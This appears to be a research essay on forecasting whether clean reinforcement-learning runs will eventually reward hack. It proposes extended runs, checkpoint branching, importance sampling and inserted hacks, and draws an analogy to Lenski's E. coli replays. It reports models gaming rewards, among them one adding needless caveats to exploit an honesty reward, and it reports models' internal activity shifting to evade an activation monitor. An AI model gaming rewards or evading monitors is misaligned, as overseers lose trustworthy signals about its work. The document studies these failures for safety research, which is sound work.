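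A rollback can remove reward hacking from a finished model's training history. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic resumed from an earlier version of the model and changed the environments. If developers repeat every affected stretch of training until it is clean, every finished model will have a clean training history, no matter how likely reward hacking was originally.

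A run can also fall short of the criterion for onset and still contain hacking that a developer would care about. In Zhang and colleagues' run, 12.33% of rollouts on the new tasks were hacks, well below the 50% that Deng and colleagues require. Hacks were also less common than other rewarded rollouts. The run might count as clean on these averages, even though hacks made up over two-fifths of the rewarded rollouts on those tasks.

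### A fraction of runs or one particular run

An experimenter wants to know what fraction of a recipe's runs would hack, while a developer usually has one expensive run and wants to know whether it will. Before training starts, the fraction is a reasonable estimate of the developer's risk, provided the recipe is the same. Once training is under way, the developer can also see which exploits the model has tried and how often they earned a reward. Because of these differences, two runs that are both clean at step 400 can have quite different chances of hacking later.

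Developers can also change how likely a run is to reward hack while it is under way. Cursor's staff watched for unexpected behaviour during training and sometimes added new rewards to correct it, for example when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments. A forecast that assumes a fixed training recipe can help developers decide whether to intervene, but it may not predict how the run will end if they do.

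One finished model may also depend on several runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, then distilling them into one model that learns to imitate them. If there were ten specialists, each with an independent 5% chance of hacking, the chance that at least one hacked would be about 40%, and the final model might learn the exploit from that specialist.

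## Which experiments would tell the two apart?

More work on existing clean runs can reveal more than new runs that stop at the same step. The table lists four ways to do this and what to expect from each.

| Experiment | If the clean runs are immune | If every run eventually hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Train the clean runs for much longer | None of them hacks | More and more of them hack |
| Restart a clean run from several checkpoints | Early restarts sometimes hack, late ones do not | Late restarts hack too, as often as early ones if the run was only lucky |
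| Track the exploit's probability | It falls fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite | Its sum grows without limit |
| Insert a few hacks into a clean run | The exploit fades again | The exploit takes over, if the run had only failed to find it |

### Training the clean runs for much longer

The simplest experiment is to continue every run that hasn't reward hacked until it has trained for many times more steps than the latest-starting hack seen so far took to appear. Wong and colleagues only doubled the length, from 400 steps to 800.

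The learning rate must not decay to near zero, as it would on a cosine schedule. Raising it again at step 400 might itself set off hacking, so a constant rate from the beginning is cleaner. Half the usual peak rate would give a 400-step run about as much total learning as the cosine schedule does.

How far the clean runs must be extended depends on how slow the slowest runs are. In the gamma frailty model with k = 2, four runs that are clean at step 400 have an 8% chance of all staying clean to step 1,600 and a 1.4% chance of all staying clean to step 4,000. If all four did stay clean to step 4,000, that would be good evidence against this model. With k = 10, however, the chance of all four staying clean to step 4,000 is still 40%, because making the runs ten times longer only multiplies the clean share by 0.79. Reducing that chance to 5% would require training the four runs for about 700,000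 steps each, or starting with about 13 clean runs and extending them to step 4,000.

### More runs or longer runs

A budget of 16,000 steps would cover 40 runs of 400 steps or 10 runs of 1,600. For the 4-billion-weight model, Deng and colleagues used about a quarter of a GPU-hour per step on A100s, an older Nvidia processor, so 16,000 steps would take about 4,100 GPU-hours. At the speed Wong and colleagues reported, they would take 320 to 480 hours on an H200.

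We can compare the two plans using the k = 2 frailty model and the cure model that nearly matches it up to step 400. In the cure model, 35.5% of runs are immune and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.0067 per step. Both models predict that 16 of 40 runs will not have hacked by step 400, and even with 40 runs, the onset steps give little help in telling the models apart.

At step 1,600, 35.5% of runs are still clean under the cure model, compared with 21.3% under the frailty model. The next table shows how many times as probable the results would be, on average, under the true model as under the other one. The averages are geometric means, calculated using the exact steps at which hacking began.

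| Plan | If the cure model is true | If the frailty model is true |
|---|---|---|
| 40 runs of 400 steps | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 runs of 800 steps | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 runs of 1,600 steps | 4.4 | 26 |
| 4 runs of 4,000 steps | 3.4 | About 140 |

Ten long runs separate the models better than forty short ones, whichever model is true, but they are much better at revealing frailty than at confirming a cure. A single onset at step 1,500 is about 360 times as probable under the frailty model as under this cure model, in which nearly all susceptible runs hack long before then. Such an onset would count against this cure model, but some of the other clean runs could still be immune. Using only four runs is risky because, even if the cure model is true, there is a 17% chance that none of them is immune.

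The experimenter can train the clean runs for longer with the same 16,000 steps by stopping each run once it hacks. Training ten runs to step 400 takes 4,000 steps. If four are still clean, the remaining 12,000 steps can take each of them to step 3,400. Under frailty, the chance that all four stay clean until then is 1.9%, compared with an 8% chance that they stay clean until step 1,600 if all ten runs are trained to that point.

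### Restarting a clean run from checkpoints

An experimenter could take checkpoints (saved copies of the model and its optimiser) from steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 of one clean run and start ten branches from each. Every branch would run for 400 steps with its own new seed and the same constant learning rate.

If the run was only lucky and the hazard is constant at 0.0023, about six of the ten branches from every checkpoint should hack. If the run became immune, about six of the branches from step 0 should hack and none of those from step 400, and the checkpoints in between would show roughly when the change happened. The difference between six in ten and none in ten has a p-value of 0.01. No hacks in ten branches is still compatible with a true hacking rate as high as 26% per branch, so branching can show that the hazard has fallen but not that it has reached zero.

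Every run starts from the same model, so a branch from step 0 is a new run of the recipe. If a run was immune from its first step, something set by its seed must be the cause, most plausibly the order of the problems. To test this, the experimenter could start some branches from step 0 with the clean run's problem order and others with a new order, while changing the random sampling in both groups. If only the first group stays clean, the problem order protects the run.

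There is some evidence that the seed affects what a run learns. Wong and colleagues trained a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, using answers from three runs that had hacked, and then used it to penalise hacking in new runs. The models' internal activity shifted substantially to evade the monitor in runs with seven other seeds, but not in runs that reused the original three. The seed mainly controlled the order of the problems, so reusing one seed in every branch could make the branches misleadingly similar.

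Branching from several clean runs can also show frailty. In the k = 2 model, about 26% of branches from step 400 would hack within another 400 steps, but the rate would vary greatly between runs. Branches from the same checkpoint share that run's hazard, so ten of them give a rough estimate of it. An ordinary run has only one onset, which is too little to estimate its hazard well.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

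Biologists have used the same method to study a rare trait. Stephen Jay Gould proposed replaying the history of life as a thought experiment and believed nobody could carry it out. Biologists have since performed many such replays on a small scale (Blount et al., 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*).

The best-known case comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, identical except for a harmless marker. They grow on a small amount of glucose in a liquid that also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. No population evolved the ability to use citrate for more than 30,000 generations, but one had done so by generation 31,500.

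Blount, Borland and Lenski published their replays of that population in 2008. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes the two explanations they tested. The trait might have required a very rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, in which case the population was lucky. Or earlier mutations might have made the final one more likely, in which case restarts from later ancestors should produce the trait more often.

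Lenski's group had frozen samples of the bacteria every 500 generations and could revive them. They restarted evolution from many of these samples, always using bacteria that could not yet use citrate. In the first experiment, populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food source and waited, 59 days in one experiment and 45 in the other.

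| Replay | Attempts | Attempts that produced citrate users | Generation of their ancestors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving populations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 | 0.0085 |
| First set of plates | 340 | 5 | 32,000 to 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Second set of plates | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 0.08 |

The p-values come from shuffling the results among the ancestors and checking how often the successful ancestors came, on average, from as late a generation as in the real results. Combining the three experiments gives a p-value below 0.0001. The largest experiment was the least decisive because only eight of its 2,800 cultures produced the trait. None of the 800 cultures from before generation 20,000 did, but there was about a 7% chance of that even if the ancestor's age made no difference.

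These results show that the chance of evolving the trait changed over time, but not that it was ever zero. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, which put an upper limit of 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation on the rate of mutation to citrate use. The estimate for later ancestors was 6.6 × 10⁻¹³. For a run to become immune to reward hacking, the chance of hacking would have to fall over time, so that late restarts led to hacking less often than early ones.

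Blount also checked whether the later bacteria mutated faster in general. They did not, since an unrelated mutation occurred at almost exactly the same rate in both groups. A training experiment needs a similar control, because a late checkpoint that resists the exploit might only have become slow to learn anything. The experimenter could reward a harmless new habit, such as a particular style of comment, and compare how quickly early and late checkpoints learn it.

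A lineage can also lose its potential to evolve a trait. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that citrate use depended on a lineage keeping that potential until competition subsided. A training run immune to reward hacking would have lost something closer to this potential.

A trait's rarity can depend on the conditions, however. Another group obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants within 12 to 100 generations by keeping the bacteria under selection for much longer at a time. Minnich and Hovde, who took part in that work, question how much the original result shows about the role of history in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). Whether a training run is immune to reward hacking likewise depends on the training recipe.

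Replays can also test whether an event that did happen was likely. The bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, restarted twenty copies of the population from 500 generations before the extinction, and it did not recur in any of them within 500 generations. They attributed the original extinction to a rare disturbance. An experimenter could similarly take a run that hacked and branch it from shortly before the hacking began. If most branches do not hack, the original run was unlikely to hack from that point.

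### Measuring an exploit too rare to sample

Extensions and branches reveal hacking only once it happens, but an experimenter can also measure how likely the exploit is at each checkpoint. In the earlier example, the exploit starts at a probability of 10⁻⁵ per rollout and declines either as exp(−t/200), in which case some runs never hack, or as 1/(1 + t/200), in which case all of them eventually do. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 2.5 at step 400, 25 at step 1,000 and 23 million at step 4,000.

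Ordinary sampling would be enough at first for the run_tests() exploit, which began at about 0.09%, but it takes more rollouts as the exploit gets rarer. At step 4,000 in the slower decline, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it would take 21 million rollouts to see ten hacks, which is more than Deng and colleagues' entire collection.

Importance sampling can reduce this cost. It deliberately produces the rare event more often, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for this. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applied it to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The method works as follows:

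1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of exploits, without any reasoning. This copy is the donor.
2. Have the donor write reasoning and answers for programming problems, and keep the opening words of its reasoning.
3. Give those opening words to the original model and let it finish the reasoning and the answer.
4. If the answer is an exploit, count it with weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original model would have written the opening y, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would.

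The average weight, counting failures as zero, estimates how often the original model would use the exploit unaided. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts, the original model would write it once in a million, and a fifth of the completions that follow it are exploits. In 1,000 attempts, the opening appears about ten times and leads to about two exploits, each with weight 10⁻⁴. The estimate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need five million rollouts on average to produce one such exploit.

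The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far too low if the donor rarely writes the openings that most often lead to exploits. EleutherAI compared its estimates with direct counts while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120b, on other types of exploit.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 |
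| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of between several dozen and about 100,000, because the donor's openings were about exploiting the test from the start. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", so the model seemed to have stumbled on them while trying to solve the problem. The openings didn't cover exploits found this way. The noisy weights pushed the last estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

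The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. With checkpoints up to about step 14, every exploit that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than every one that did not. When Claude, a model from a different family, wrote the openings, the predictions were little better than chance.

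That perfect score covers only 16 cases, six that exceeded 10% and ten that did not. Eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly checked whether the method could distinguish models trained to exploit from models that were not. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, rather than reinforcement learning. It concluded that the method can't certify a run as safe, partly because a model may find an exploit that nobody is monitoring.

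Using the method to test for immunity would be harder still, because the size of its error varied between checkpoints. A constant-factor error would not matter, since multiplying every probability by the same number does not change whether their sum is finite. But between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. Someone who relied on the estimate alone could have concluded that the exploit was disappearing. Before trusting such a decline in a clean run, an experimenter should check the estimates against direct counts for as long as the exploit is common enough to count.

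Even an accurate probability covers only discovery. Takeover requires a different experiment.

### Inserting hacks into a clean run

An experimenter can measure the chance of takeover by copying a clean run and replacing a few of the copy's rollouts with hacks. For the run_tests() task, inserting one hack per step for 20 steps would be about four times the natural rate at the start of training. The experimenter would then stop inserting hacks and train both the altered copy and an untouched one for several hundred more steps.

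If the exploit takes over only in the altered copy, the clean run probably didn't discover it often enough. If the exploit fades there, discovery was not the main obstacle. The four clean runs of Wong and colleagues may already be a natural version of this test, since they probably sampled the exploit many times without it taking over.

The experimenter should insert the hacks on problems the run still fails, where they earn a large advantage, and could insert them on solved problems as a control. Inserting the same number of hacks into a new run would show whether that number is enough for hacking to start taking over.

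The inserted hacks should also resemble what the model might write itself. Training on text to which a model assigns very low probability can change its weights more than training on its own typical answers, so hacks written by another model could cause a takeover that would not happen naturally. One solution is to describe the exploit to the clean model, collect the hacks it writes, and train on them with the description removed from the prompt.

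The result may depend heavily on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights learned to hack very slowly, if at all, during reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A model that can find exploits may therefore rarely use them unless asked.

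If the exploit takes over after insertion, the run is vulnerable, but it might never have hacked without the inserted examples, for instance if top-p sampling had cut off every way for the exploit to begin. If the exploit fades, the run has shown resistance only at that checkpoint and dose. Repeating the insertion at later checkpoints of an extended run would show whether the resistance lasts. With four clean runs, an altered and an untouched copy of each, and 400 steps per copy, one round would take 3,200 steps, a fifth of the budget above.
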